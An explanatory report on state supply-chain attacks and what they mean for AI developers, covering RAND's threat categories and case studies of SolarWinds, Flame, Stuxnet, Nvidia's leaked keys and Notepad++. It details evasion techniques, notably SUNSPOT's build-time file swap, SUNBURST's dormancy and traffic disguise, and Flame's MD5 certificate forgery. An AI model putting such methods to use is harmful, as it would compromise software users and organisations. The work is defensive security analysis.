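# State supply-chain compromises and what they mean for AI developers

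## What a supply-chain compromise is and why strong perimeters do not stop it

A supply-chain compromise is an attack that reaches its target by tampering with a product, component or service that the target gets from someone else. The attacker might alter a program before its vendor ships it, slip code into a free library that thousands of programmers download, modify network equipment on its way to the buyer, or steal a contractor's login. Intelligence services have used these methods against organisations that had spent heavily on their own security. Developers of advanced AI are exposed in the same way, because they rent or buy computers with other companies' chips and build their software on open-source code, much of it written by strangers.

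An organisation's usual defence is its perimeter, the controls that separate its systems from outsiders, such as firewalls, login checks, mail filters and locked doors. A supplier's product passes all of them because the organisation's own staff bought it, installed it and opened the firewall for it. If an attacker has put a backdoor (a hidden function that gives access to whoever knows of it) in the product, the attacker can get in without breaking through the perimeter.

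*Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2021), a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes two common features of software that make a supply-chain compromise more dangerous. First, many products need high privileges to work, especially antivirus and remote-management tools. Installers often request more privileges than the product needs, and customers tend to accept without checking. These tools also run on nearly every machine in a network, including the servers that control everyone's accounts, and administrators commonly exclude them from antivirus scans because the scans slow them down or flag their normal work as suspicious. Second, installed products stay in constant contact with their vendors, so an attacker who controls a vendor has a continuing route into its customers' networks. If a customer finds the attacker and shuts him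 out, he can return through the same vendor.

### From source code to installed program

When a company buys a program to monitor its own network, it trusts every programmer at the vendor who writes the source code, as well as anyone who has gained access to their accounts.

Very little of the finished product is the vendor's own work. The rest is dependencies, outside code that the program needs to run or to be built. Each open-source dependency has one or more maintainers, people with the authority to change and release it, and the vendor has usually not read what they release. In 2018 someone added malicious code as a dependency of event-stream, a popular JavaScript package, to steal Bitcoin. It went unnoticed for nearly two months and 8 million downloads. An attacker does not need a popular package, however. CISA describes twelve malicious libraries that researchers found the same year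 in the main public index for Python, with names such as "diango" and "dajngo" that programmers might type by mistake for "django". They did everything the real library did and also let the attacker control the machine remotely.

The build system comes next. It consists of the machines and scripts that turn source code into the product shipped to customers, who must trust whoever administers those machines. Code that an attacker inserts at this step ends up in the product without appearing in the source code that reviewers read. The attackers who compromised the software firm SolarWinds used this method in 2020.

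The vendor then signs the result. Code signing means attaching a cryptographic signature that shows which key holder released a program and that it has not changed since. The vendor runs the program P through a hash function H, which yields a short number that changes if any byte of P changes. It then uses a private key, which only the vendor should hold, to compute a signature s from H(P). The customer's computer hashes the file P′ that arrived and checks H(P′) against s with the vendor's public key. The check succeeds only if P′ matches the signed P byte for byte and the signer had the private key.

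That guarantee is strong but narrow. According to NIST (2018), the US standards institute, a signature identifies "who was in control of the code at the time it was signed". Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues (2018), from NIST and the National Security Agency, describe the same two properties, integrity and origin, for operating systems, phone apps and the software inside hardware. Neither property covers anything that happened before signing. If a dependency or the build system has already put a backdoor into P, the vendor signs the backdoor too, and every customer's check succeeds. The signature is genuine and proves that P came from the vendor, but it doesn't show that P is safe. If the attacker has taken the key or the signing system itself, the signature proves only that somebody used the key.

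At delivery, the customer must also trust the people who run the vendor's update servers. Every update repeats the whole process, so a customer who inspected last month's version has learned little about this month's. An attacker who controls the update channel can also withhold updates, as CISA points out, leaving a known flaw unpatched on the targeted machines. Finally, the customer's own administrator installs the program and grants it the privileges it requests.

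### From chip to data centre

A server passes through more hands than a program does, and far fewer of the steps leave evidence the buyer can check. One company designs the processor, often using circuit blocks licensed from others. A foundry manufactures it, and other firms package and test it. A board maker mounts it alongside many other components, including a small controller that lets administrators operate the server remotely. Several of these parts contain firmware, which is software that is stored in the hardware and runs beneath the operating system, and each part's firmware may come from a different company. An assembler puts the server together, carriers and distributors move it, and technicians install it in the data centre and maintain it for years.

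Signatures help protect firmware, because many processors hold their maker's public key and will not start firmware whose signature does not match it. As with programs, though, firmware containing a backdoor starts normally if it has been signed. The circuit itself cannot be checked this way, because the buyer cannot compute a chip's hash and compare it with the designer's. Checking that a chip contains only what its designer drew means imaging it layer by layer, which destroys it. So for the physical steps, the buyer relies on contracts, seals, inspection and the honesty of many people.

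CISA divides a product's life into six phases (design, development, distribution, deployment, maintenance and disposal) and gives an example for each. In 2012, researchers from a large US software company found malware on 20 percent of the computers they tested. The machines had picked it up after leaving the factory, somewhere among the distributors, carriers and resellers. The researchers were investigating counterfeit software, so the sample wasn't random and the figure doesn't show how common the problem is, but it does show that securing the factory isn't enough. The risk continues after a machine is retired. In 2019, a researcher bought 85 old computers, phones and drives and found that only two had been properly wiped.

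### RAND's classification of attacks and attackers

The most detailed attempt to sort these risks for AI companies comes from the research organisation RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by RAND (2024), is about protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model and that suffice to run it elsewhere. It lists 38 ways of stealing them, three of which are supply-chain attacks:

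- **Services and equipment the organisation uses.** This runs from AI chips and operating systems to chat software, office printers and the wiring in the walls. The thieves who took the financial data of 110 million customers of the US retailer Target got into its network by way of the heating and cooling system.
- **Code and infrastructure incorporated into the codebase.** Dependencies belong here, along with the tools that programmers build with. RAND notes that outside code is often the larger part of what an organisation runs.
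- **Vendors with access to information.** The vendor's product may be untouched, but the vendor holds the target's data or a login to its systems. A group based in China used a subcontractor's stolen credential to enter the US Office of Personnel Management, and the breach affected tens of millions of background-check records.

CISA would not count the last of these as a supply-chain attack. It calls the abuse of a supplier's existing connection a "trusted relationship attack" and keeps the term supply-chain attack for malicious code that enters a product before delivery. RAND's wider usage is more useful to a defender, since a contractor's password can give access to the same servers as a tampered update. But RAND is inconsistent in defining supply-chain attacks as intentional and then giving Log4Shell as an example, a flaw in a widely used logging library that nobody is known to have planted.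 Anyone who finds an accidental flaw can exploit it, while a planted flaw serves whoever planted it and raises the question of who was responsible.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel on the theft of research ideas, adds a separate heading for "front operations and ruses". RAND's 2024 list had put one such case under vendors. Yahoo News reported that the planners of Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, set up several front companies to get a single mechanic inside, and attacked five vendors beforehand.

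RAND also grades attackers from OC1 to OC5 (OC stands for operational capacity) by what they can put into a single operation. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by which of these attackers a system should withstand.

| Attacker category | Resources for one operation | Typical actors | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
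| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual hackers, groups on low-priority jobs | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professionals |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders with far less money but real access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | SL3: likely stops syndicates and insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Many intelligence agencies; the top states can run over 100 such operations a year | SL4: likely stops most standard operations by leading states |
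| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The handful of operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most of these |

RAND deliberately uses weaker wording in the last row. In 2024 it judged that no organisation could yet reach SL5. Among many other requirements, SL5 would limit a developer to software and hardware that it makes itself or gets from an extremely reliable source.

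The skill and time needed for a supply-chain compromise vary widely. The 20 experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated software routes feasible for attackers of every category, including amateurs, and hardware routes much harder for OC1 and OC2. CISA describes software supply-chain attacks as typically demanding strong technical skill and long commitment. That description fits the harder end of the range, such as getting into one chosen vendor's build system and staying there unseen for months. At the easier end, anyone can upload a package with a misspelt name in an afternoon, and CISA agrees that criminals manage attacks like that. The expert scores are also uncertain, as RAND's 2024 panel disagreed widely about supply-chain attacks, more than it did about ordinary hacking.

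### Why states choose this route, and what it costs them

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, has kept a count of known cases. *Survey of Supply Chain Attacks* (2020), a post on the blog Schneier on Security, reproduces its first findings of at least 27 state attacks on the software supply chain, by states including Russia, China, North Korea, Iran, India, Egypt, the United States and Vietnam. A year later, *Breaking Trust* (Herr, Loomis and colleagues, 2021) listed 117 attacks over a decade, at least 32 of them by states. A quarter of the attacks came through software updates. States therefore account for over a quarter of the known attacks, and that figure is a minimum. National-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public, so any history of the method draws disproportionately on operations that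 were caught.

Supply-chain compromises interest states partly because states can wait for results. A criminal group needs income, whereas an intelligence service can pay a team for years before it sees a return. The bigger reason is probably that states can reuse their work. RAND argues that outsiders overestimate what an attack costs a state because they count the whole effort, when the state has already paid for most of it and only has to cover the next use. A compromised vendor is an extreme case because the attacker does the hard work once and can then choose among all of the vendor's customers, including some he had not thought of when he started.

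Unlike criminal syndicates, states can also compromise a supply chain without hacking, by requiring a company on their territory to cooperate or by reaching a secret agreement with it. This is the worst case for a customer abroad, because the vendor's engineers, build system and signing key may all be working as the vendor intends.

This breadth also has drawbacks for the attacker. In 2017 hackers whom CISA identifies as Russian spread destructive malware, later named NotPetya, through tax software popular in Ukraine. It disrupted shipping, finance and healthcare around the world, at an estimated cost of more than $10 billion. Breadth also makes discovery more likely, because any one customer might find the malicious code and publish it, and the attacker could then lose every target reached through that vendor. Governments have also retaliated. The US Justice Department charged alleged members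 of APT41, a China-based group that CISA says routinely undermines code signing, and the United States expelled ten Russian diplomats in April 2021, partly over SolarWinds. None of this seems likely to deter a state that wants the access badly enough.

### Theft, lasting access and sabotage

What the attacker does after getting in depends on his aim, and three aims recur in the known cases.

To steal secrets, an attacker needs a way to get data out of a network as well as a way in. The theft of the background-check records is the standard example. At an AI developer, the obvious target is the model weights. For the largest models these run to terabytes, and moving that much data out gives defenders a fair chance to notice. Smaller secrets are harder to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that a valuable training method can leak in a brief conversation or a short written description,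 and a cryptographic key is even smaller.

Lasting access means staying in a system unnoticed in order to use it later. It needs very little traffic, perhaps an occasional message from the planted code to a command server, the attacker's machine that sends it orders. The Atlantic Council's *Deep impact* describes a Russian group, Energetic Bear, that gained control of the interfaces US power-company engineers use to operate circuit breakers. The group could have cut off electricity to homes and businesses.

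Sabotage damages or disables something, as NotPetya and Stuxnet did. It may require no more technical access than Energetic Bear already had, so defenders who find a foothold in a sensitive system often cannot tell whether the intruder meant to spy or to sabotage. Sabotage does not require sending data out, so limits on outgoing data, which are among the better protections for weights, do little against it. RAND's security levels cover only theft. They exclude the poisoning of training data and treat protecting a model's integrity as a separate problem, so a developer could fully meet SL4 or SL5 and still have no assurance that its model was free of tampering.

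## SolarWinds: malicious code inserted while the product was being built

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells software that organisations use to run their networks. Its Orion platform monitors servers, applications and network equipment from inside the customer's network, which requires high privileges. According to Krebs on Security (2021), a security news site, Orion's users included many Fortune 500 firms and a large part of the US federal government. In the spring of 2020 SolarWinds shipped Orion updates containing a backdoor, later named SUNBURST. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded them, and the attackers then broke into a small fraction of those customers' networks. The US and British governments blame Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR.

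A separate piece of malicious software, SUNSPOT, added the backdoor while SolarWinds' own machines were turning source code into a product. The backdoor was never in the source code that the company's programmers worked on.

### From first access to the first infected update

SolarWinds has revised its estimate of when the attackers arrived to an earlier date. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, published on 11 January 2021, put the earliest suspicious activity in September 2019, and Krebs on Security gives the date as 4 September. By August 2021, the company's lawyers, Merrigan and Phillips (2021), had told the Senate that investigators had found unauthorised access as early as January 2019.

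The attackers spent most of that year studying the company. In an update about five months into its investigation, SolarWinds said they had continuing access to its development systems and Office 365 email for at least nine months before October 2019. They stole credentials, got into some employees' email accounts, and assembled files that SolarWinds believes contained source code for Orion and other products. They also moved a file that may have contained customer names and details of the servers running Orion, which would have helped them choose targets.

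The attackers made harmless changes to the October 2019 version of Orion, apparently to test whether code added during a build would reach the finished product, and it did. Kevin Mandia, then chief executive of FireEye, the security firm that later discovered the backdoor, described this "dry run" at the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021). He said the attackers took another four to five months to design the real implant.

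On 20 February 2020, the attackers began inserting SUNBURST into Orion builds. SolarWinds signed one of the infected files on 24 March and released affected versions between March and June. The attackers removed their code from the build environment in June, and SolarWinds did not learn of the compromise until December. Nobody outside the operation knows why the attackers stopped then. Plausibly, they already had access to more networks than they could use, and each further build risked a SolarWinds programmer noticing the code.

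### How SUNSPOT swapped one file

SolarWinds hired the security firm CrowdStrike after the discovery, and CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* explains how the tool worked. Orion's source code consists of many text files. When SolarWinds builds the product, a Microsoft program called MsBuild.exe manages the compilation of those files into software that a computer can run. SUNSPOT ran on the build server and took advantage of the short interval before the compiler read one particular file:

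1. A scheduled task started SUNSPOT each time the server booted. Its file name imitated a Windows component, and it kept an encrypted log under a name that suggested a different, legitimate product.
2. Once a second, SUNSPOT went through the list of running programs looking for MsBuild.exe.
3. When it found a copy, it read that program's memory to recover the command that had launched it. If the command did not refer to the Orion project, SUNSPOT left the build alone.
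4. If it did, SUNSPOT computed a hash of the source file InventoryManager.cs and compared it with a stored value. It also decrypted its own replacement file and checked the hash of that. A mismatch in either stopped the swap.
5. SUNSPOT saved a copy of the original file and moved the replacement into its place. The compiler then read the replacement like any other source file.
6. SUNSPOT waited for MsBuild.exe to finish, restored the original and deleted the saved copy.

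Much of this design was meant to prevent a failed build. If Orion had stopped compiling, SolarWinds' programmers would have looked for the cause on the machine where SUNSPOT was running. The hash check was there because a replacement written for one version of InventoryManager.cs might not fit the next. The check implies that the attackers already had an exact copy of the file, which fits the evidence that they took source code. It also implies that any edit SolarWinds made to the file would have disabled SUNSPOT until the attackers supplied a new replacement.

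Compilers print warnings about untidy code, so the attackers also surrounded their additions with instructions that turned the warnings off and then back on. The lines that launched the backdoor, SUNBURST, discarded any error it caused, so a fault in it was less likely to disrupt Orion. The attackers apparently also had a way to make SUNSPOT finish any file swap before exiting, because killing it halfway could have left the altered file on disk.

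CrowdStrike found that the attackers had also taken precautions against later investigators. The encryption key and a related value in SUNSPOT also occur in several popular video games, so a virus scanner searching for them would raise false alarms. The attackers had removed programmers' comments and meaningful names from SUNBURST's source code, so it closely resembled the code an analyst reconstructs from a finished program.

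### Why source review and signing missed the change

SolarWinds found that the attackers never modified the repository, the central store of the product's source code. The altered version of InventoryManager.cs existed only on the build server and only while a build was running. The original was back in place afterward, so a reviewer could have read every line of Orion in the repository without finding anything wrong.

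SolarWinds signed the update after compiling it, so its genuine signature covered the backdoor too. A suspicious customer could not have detected the backdoor by downloading the update again or comparing its hash with another customer's copy, because both copies would have contained it.

Official certification would probably not have caught the backdoor either. SolarWinds had submitted earlier Orion versions for evaluation under Common Criteria, an international scheme for assessing product security, but none of the three infected ones. An evaluation can take up to a year, so many releases are never evaluated. Merrigan and Phillips, representing SolarWinds, told the Senate that testing at the level the company used would not have revealed the backdoor. SolarWinds had an interest in that answer, but it is believable because that level does not include deep penetration testing.

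SolarWinds could have exposed SUNSPOT by comparing the shipped program with one built from the same source on a machine the attackers did not control. It has since started building its software in three separate environments, each with different login credentials, and comparing the results. An attacker would now have to make the same change in all three to escape detection. The comparison would not detect malicious code already in the repository or in a dependency, because all three builds would include it.

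### What SUNBURST did inside a customer's network

Customers' administrators downloaded and installed the infected update themselves. Orion then loaded the altered component during normal operation. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims*, the report that made the backdoor public, describes what happened next.

SUNBURST stayed inactive for a randomly chosen period of 12 to 14 days, measured from the date on its own file. An administrator who tested the update for a week before installing it everywhere would have seen no suspicious traffic, and one who noticed something odd later would have had little reason to connect it with an update installed two weeks earlier.

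It then confirmed that the machine belonged to an organisation's Windows domain, a group of centrally managed computers. This check was probably meant to avoid researchers' isolated test machines. Next it compared the machine's running programs, background services and drivers with built-in lists of security and analysis tools. The lists held hashes instead of names, so analysts had to guess names and hash them to identify the tools. If SUNBURST found anything listed, it stopped and tried again later. If it found a listed service, it first changed a Windows setting to disable that service. Mandia simplified when he told the senators that SUNBURST looked for nearly 50 products and shut them down. FireEye's analysis shows that it switched off some and hid from others.

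Once the machine passed these checks, SUNBURST looked up one of SolarWinds' own internet addresses to test the connection. It then made its first contact with the attackers through the domain name system (DNS), the directory that translates internet names into numerical addresses. It requested the address of a name it had just generated under a domain the attackers controlled. The name contained an identifier for the machine and an encoded form of the victim's domain name, so the attackers could tell from the request whose network they had reached. They sorted their victims through their replies, which could shut SUNBURST down permanently or direct it to a command server.

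Once connected to a command server, SUNBURST could send a description of the machine, transfer and run files, end programs and restart the computer. It disguised these exchanges as the Orion Improvement Program, a legitimate Orion protocol, so a network analyst would have seen an Orion server sending Orion-like traffic. The commands arrived in pieces scattered among strings that resembled routine software identifiers. SUNBURST stored its settings in Orion's existing configuration file and waited for random intervals between lookups, usually from a minute to two hours and up to nine hours after an error.

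### Why well-defended victims saw nothing for months

The victims included Microsoft and FireEye, two of the organisations best equipped to find an intruder. Other victims included the US Treasury, the Justice Department and the federal courts' administrative office, where investigators found Teardrop, a program the attackers installed through SUNBURST on networks they wanted to explore further.

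SUNBURST's disguise explains only part of the delay. Once inside, the attackers first sought credentials and the means to forge login tokens, and they routinely removed their backdoors once they could log in like staff. After that, the main trace they left was an employee's account connecting remotely, as nearly everyone's did during the pandemic. They also limited their activity. Mandia said they might spend three hours in FireEye's network one day and not return for a week.

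The attackers made it difficult for one victim's discovery to help another, in many cases by using separate servers for each victim. They gave those servers names copied from the victim's own machines and mostly used internet addresses in the victim's country. Local addresses would have helped them blend in with normal traffic, which George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, thought was all they wanted. With American victims, the attackers may also have benefited because the National Security Agency is not allowed to monitor domestic networks. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought they had worked out that US servers made detection less likely.

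Before SUNBURST was discovered, SolarWinds had handled two customer support cases that it later identified as possibly related. It investigated one with the customer and two outside security companies, but none of them found the cause. The other came in November 2020. Information sharing was slow even after the discovery. Microsoft's contracts prevented it from telling one federal agency that another had been breached, so it had to ask each breached agency to warn the others itself.

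Participants in the Senate Intelligence Committee hearing also disagreed about whether basic precautions would have been enough. Senator Ron Wyden pointed out that Orion did not need an internet connection to work, and Sudhakar Ramakrishna, SolarWinds' chief executive since January 2021, confirmed this. The Internal Revenue Service had installed Orion on a server with no internet connection, so the malware could not contact the attackers. Mandia doubted that firewalls were a remedy, saying that FireEye carries out more than 600 simulated attacks a year and that a firewall had never stopped one.

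Blocking Orion's outgoing traffic would have defeated the backdoor, so Wyden has the stronger argument on that narrow question. SolarWinds itself says that SUNBURST could not have affected customers whose servers had no internet access, and few customers would have lost anything they needed by cutting Orion off from the internet. But Mandia is right that the attackers had other routes, so blocking the traffic would not necessarily have kept them out. The Wall Street Journal reported that about 30 percent of the victims had no connection to SolarWinds' software, and Mandia said that the most common alternative was trying passwords leaked from other services.

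### How FireEye found it

*Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (Mandia, 2021) dates the discovery to late November 2020, when an alert showed that a second phone had been registered to receive an employee's login codes. According to Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia*, this often happens when a popular new phone comes out, and FireEye's systems gave the alert a severity of zero. Someone followed it up anyway and found that the employee had not registered the phone. The attackers, who already had the employee's password, had registered a device of their own.

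FireEye put about 100 people on the investigation. Dark Reading's *Mandia Alerted NSA on FireEye's SolarWinds Breach* (2021) recounts that Mandia travelled to the National Security Agency shortly before Thanksgiving. On 8 December FireEye announced that a state-sponsored group had taken the tools the company used to test customers' defences, but it still did not know how the attackers had got in.

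The earliest trace of the attackers was on a server running SolarWinds software. After exhausting nearly every other lead, FireEye's analysts took the software apart. The update had 18,000 files, 3,500 of them executable, and the analysts worked through more than a million lines of low-level code before they found the implant. "This was the last place you'd look for an intrusion," Mandia told the senators. Few victims could have done the same. FireEye investigates breaches for a living and had recording tools in place before the attackers arrived, yet it noticed the intrusion only because they triggered an alert that many firms would have ignored.

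FireEye told SolarWinds about the compromise on 12 December and published its findings the next day. The FBI had telephoned SolarWinds on the 11th about an unspecified issue, then faxed the company's general line a request to preserve records. FireEye also found a feature in SUNBURST that could stop the malware running, and used it as a kill switch with help from Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy. The kill switch did not remove the attackers from networks where they had already set up other access.

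Mandia thought someone would have found the operation eventually. He said that government officials were not surprised when he described it to them, and that the implant accounted for oddities people had noticed but could not explain. He may have been right, but by then the infected updates had been circulating for more than eight months.

### Who was responsible

In its first report, FireEye named no country and called the attackers UNC2452, a label for a group it had not yet identified. CrowdStrike did not attribute the attack either. Investigators normally compare the traces that programming tools leave in finished code across cases, but CrowdStrike's analysts found that the attackers had removed them. The internet addresses used against FireEye were also hard to compare with earlier cases, because neither Microsoft nor the intelligence agencies had seen them before.

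The companies that did point to Russia therefore relied largely on the attackers' behaviour. FireEye's reasons, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, were the careful data collection, the specific keyword searches and the type of breach. Mandia told the senators in February 2021 that the evidence was most consistent with Russian espionage and did not fit China, North Korea or Iran well. Smith went further and said Microsoft had substantial evidence pointing to Russia's foreign intelligence agency and none pointing elsewhere. Kurtz could neither confirm nor contradict the US government's statement that the attackers were probably Russian.

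MITRE's *SolarWinds Compromise* (2023), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers and their methods, records that the US and British governments formally attributed the operation to the SVR on 15 April 2021 and linked it to the hacking group known as APT29 or Cozy Bear. FireEye's threat researchers merged UNC2452 into APT29 in 2022. The attribution is firm by the standards of the field, because two governments and the company that discovered the backdoor agree on it.

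The number of people involved is much less certain. Smith said that Microsoft's engineers estimated at least 1,000, judging from the work they could see in the later break-ins. RAND uses the same figure for its highest category of attacker, OC5. But Microsoft's figure was a guess at the size of the whole campaign, so the team that worked on SolarWinds may have been far smaller.

### What nobody has established

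SolarWinds still did not know how the attackers first got in when Merrigan and Phillips wrote to the Senate in August 2021. Its investigators had three leading candidates: a previously unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing against an external login page, and the theft of an employee's credentials through a deceptive email or malicious website. They could not choose among these because too little data survived from that period. The earliest evidence of the attackers dates from January 2019, but they may have got in before then. SolarWinds rules out a known flaw that it had failed to patch, but it is hard to see how it can be sure without the missing records.

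The company also could not determine what was in the files the attackers assembled or how much source code they took. By then it had searched hundreds of terabytes of data and thousands of virtual build systems, according to Channel Futures' *SolarWinds Hack*.

No one knows whether the attackers also used SUNSPOT or a similar tool elsewhere. SolarWinds found no trace of SUNBURST in more than 70 of its other products. But SUNSPOT depended on a standard Microsoft build program, the name of one project and the contents of one file, so an attacker with similar access to another software company could adapt it. Ramakrishna warned that similar tampering might already be under way at other companies, and Mandia assumed the attackers had moved on to their next method.

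## Hijacked software updates and forged or stolen signing certificates

The SolarWinds attackers changed the product before the company signed it. An attacker who cannot get into a vendor's build system can try to pass off his own program as the vendor's next update. To do that, he has to get past the update client, the program on the customer's machine that checks for new versions and installs them.

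### What an update client checks

A careful client goes through roughly these steps:

1. It asks the vendor's server whether a newer version exists and where to download it.
2. It downloads the file and checks the signature.
3. It checks the certificate that came with the signature. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named company, and the organisation that issues it is a certificate authority. The client follows the signatures upward until it reaches an authority that the operating system already trusts, called a root.
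4. It confirms that the certificate permits code signing, that it was in date when the vendor used it, and that the authority has not revoked it.
5. It confirms that the signer is the expected vendor, since other companies can get certificates too, and that the file is newer than the installed version.

The client then runs the installer, often with full control of the machine. An attacker can get a malicious file installed by forging a certificate, stealing a signing key, or redirecting a client that skips some of the checks.

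### How Flame's creators forged a Microsoft certificate

Security researchers found the espionage malware Flame in May 2012, mostly on machines in Iran. It recorded keystrokes, Skype conversations, screens and microphone audio. *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, by Fillinger and Stevens, describes how Flame also spread across local networks by posing as Windows Update, using a file whose signature chained to a Microsoft root certificate.

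The forgery began with Microsoft's licensing service for Terminal Server, a product that lets many people work on one Windows machine remotely. The service issued certificates to organisations that ran the product, and they could get one without any access to Microsoft's internal systems. According to McAfee's *Spreading the Flame*, the certificates were meant only to authenticate users, but a configuration mistake allowed them to sign code as well.

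In Cryptography Engineering's *Flame certificates collisions oh my* (2012), the cryptographer Matthew Green wondered why the attackers hadn't just used an ordinary licensing certificate. *Analyzing the MD5 collision in Flame*, a talk by the security researcher Alexander Sotirov, explains that such a certificate could sign code for Windows XP, but Vista and Windows 7 rejected it. The certificate contained an extra field, the "Microsoft Hydra" extension, which Microsoft had marked as critical. Newer versions of Windows didn't recognize this extension, and they reject any certificate with an unrecognized critical extension.

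The attackers therefore needed a certificate that had Microsoft's signature but not the extension. They got one through a hash collision, which is a pair of different files with the same hash. An authority signs only a certificate's hash, so its signature on one file in the pair is also valid for the other.

The licensing service used MD5, a hash function from 1991 that produces 128 bits. Researchers published the first real MD5 collisions in 2004, but the two files could differ only in a short stretch of random-looking bytes, which is of little use to a forger. A later technique, the chosen-prefix collision, removed that limit. The attacker picks two different beginnings, A and B, and computes short blocks X and Y such that

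MD5(A‖X‖S) = MD5(B‖Y‖S)

for any shared ending S, where ‖ means "followed by". This works because MD5 reads a file in 64-byte blocks and updates a running value after each one. The attacker first tries a huge number of continuations of A and B until the two running values differ in a convenient way. He then adds specially computed blocks, four pairs in Flame's case, that cancel the remaining difference. Once the running values match, an identical ending keeps them matched.

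In Flame's case, A was the beginning of a harmless licensing certificate and B the beginning of the forged one. Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012) lists the conditions that made the attack possible. The hardest part was predicting the serial number and validity dates, which the certificate authority filled in, before computing X and Y. The authority used predictable serial numbers, and the attackers could request a series of certificates to learn the pattern. If they guessed correctly, Microsoft signed the harmless certificate and they copied the signature onto the forged one; otherwise, they had to start again.

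The shared ending S still contained the Hydra extension, so the attackers put it inside the Issuer Unique Identifier, an obsolete field that Microsoft's software doesn't use. Windows treated the field's contents as meaningless data. Microsoft's analysts later found the "missing" extensions there.

Besides the forged certificate, an attacker needed a position between the victim and the update server, Mike Reavey of Microsoft said in a statement quoted by Infosecurity Magazine. Flame got that position through a Windows feature that lets computers automatically find a proxy, a machine that relays their web traffic. An infected machine offered itself to other computers on its network as the proxy for Windows Update and forced them to fall back from encrypted to unencrypted connections. It then sent them the signed file, which installed Flame without the attackers having to break into Microsoft's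 update servers.

Fillinger and Stevens reconstructed much of the calculation from the forged certificate alone, because nobody has found the harmless certificate it was built to collide with. In their closest-fitting reconstruction, one collision took 2^49.3 MD5 steps, or about 40,000 hours on a single processor core. A university group could do that in three days with about 560 cores, although the attackers probably needed many attempts. The best published method would have taken about 2^44.55 steps, roughly one twenty-seventh of the work. So the attackers knew a great deal about cryptanalysis, but nothing about this collision suggests that they were ahead of public research.

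Microsoft's neglect of the licensing service probably mattered more than the attackers' mathematics. The forged certificate is valid from 19 February 2010, about a year after academics publicly used the same kind of collision to create a rogue certificate authority. Microsoft had been moving away from MD5 since at least 2008 but overlooked this service.

The malware analysts who first studied Flame were nearly certain that a state had built it. The Washington Post, citing unnamed officials and experts, reported that it was a joint American and Israeli operation. This attribution is weaker than that of SolarWinds because no government has formally made it.

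### Stolen keys: Stuxnet and Nvidia

An attacker who steals a signing key does not have to break the cryptography. Stuxnet, the malware used to sabotage Natanz, installed two drivers, which are programs that run in the core of the operating system. One loaded Stuxnet's code whenever Windows started, and the other hid its files. Both had genuine signatures made with the key of Realtek, a Taiwanese chip company whose drivers are common on ordinary PCs. Verisign, which had issued Realtek's certificate, revoked it in July 2010. Researchers then found a similar driver signed with the key of JMicron, another Taiwanese chip company.

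Realtek and JMicron had offices in the same science park in Hsinchu, which led to speculation that someone had stolen their signing keys in person. Malware on the companies' computers could equally have copied the keys, and nobody has publicly established which happened. Press reports attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it.

In February 2022 Lapsus$, a criminal group that stole companies' data and threatened to publish it, broke into the chip maker Nvidia and leaked two of its code-signing certificates along with their private keys. Within days, researchers found malware signed with the certificates, including password stealers and remote-control tools. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them because Microsoft had made an exception for old certificates so that older hardware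 would keep working.

Neither theft gave anyone control of an update channel. Stuxnet spread largely through USB drives and local networks, and the people who used Nvidia's keys still had to get their malware onto a machine some other way. But an attacker who combined a stolen key with a redirected update could pass every check listed above.

### Why revocation works slowly

When a signing key is stolen, the certificate authority can revoke the certificate by adding it to a published list, and computers that check the list should reject it. But someone has to notice the theft first, which can account for most of the delay. The Realtek signatures on Stuxnet's drivers dated from January 2010. A Belarusian antivirus company found the malware in June, and Verisign revoked the certificate a month later.

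The revocation then has to reach each machine. Computers keep old copies of the revocation list for a while, and many programs accept a certificate if they cannot contact the authority to check it. Windows loads some drivers before it has a network connection, so it can't check their certificates online first. Machines in an isolated plant, like the ones Stuxnet was built to reach, may never receive the revocation.

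Vendors usually get their signatures timestamped by an independent service so that programs remain valid after the certificate expires. If the authority revokes a certificate only from the day it acts, malware with an earlier timestamp still passes signature checks. Backdating the revocation blocks the malware but also invalidates every genuine program signed with the certificate after the backdated date. Realtek's and Nvidia's drivers ran on millions of machines, so a strict revocation could have done more visible damage than the malware. A vendor can reduce the disruption by re-signing its products and getting customers to install them before the old certificate stops working. OpenAI faced the same task when it replaced its own certificates.

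Microsoft acted much faster over Flame because it controlled both the certificate authority and the operating system. Within days of the discovery, it shipped an emergency update that invalidated the whole family of licensing certificates, past and present. It then began hardening Windows Update further, according to Microsoft's *Security Advisory 2718704 collision attack details WU update rollout* (2012). But by then the forged certificate was more than two years old and had expired that February.

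### Notepad++: redirecting a client that checked too little

In 2025 attackers sent malicious updates to some users of Notepad++, a free text editor popular with programmers. They did this without forging or stealing a certificate, because the editor's update client didn't verify what it downloaded. According to Security Affairs' *Notepad++ fixed updater bugs that allowed malicious update hijacking*, the client fetched a short file containing a download link, then saved and ran whatever was at that link. *CVE-2025-15556* (2026), an entry by Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, confirms that versions before 8.8.9 cryptographically verified neither the link file nor the installer.

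Notepad++ also lacked a Windows code-signing certificate when it released version 8.8.2 on 30 June (Notepad++, 2025). It provided a separate signature that users could check by hand with another program, but this did not protect automatic updates.

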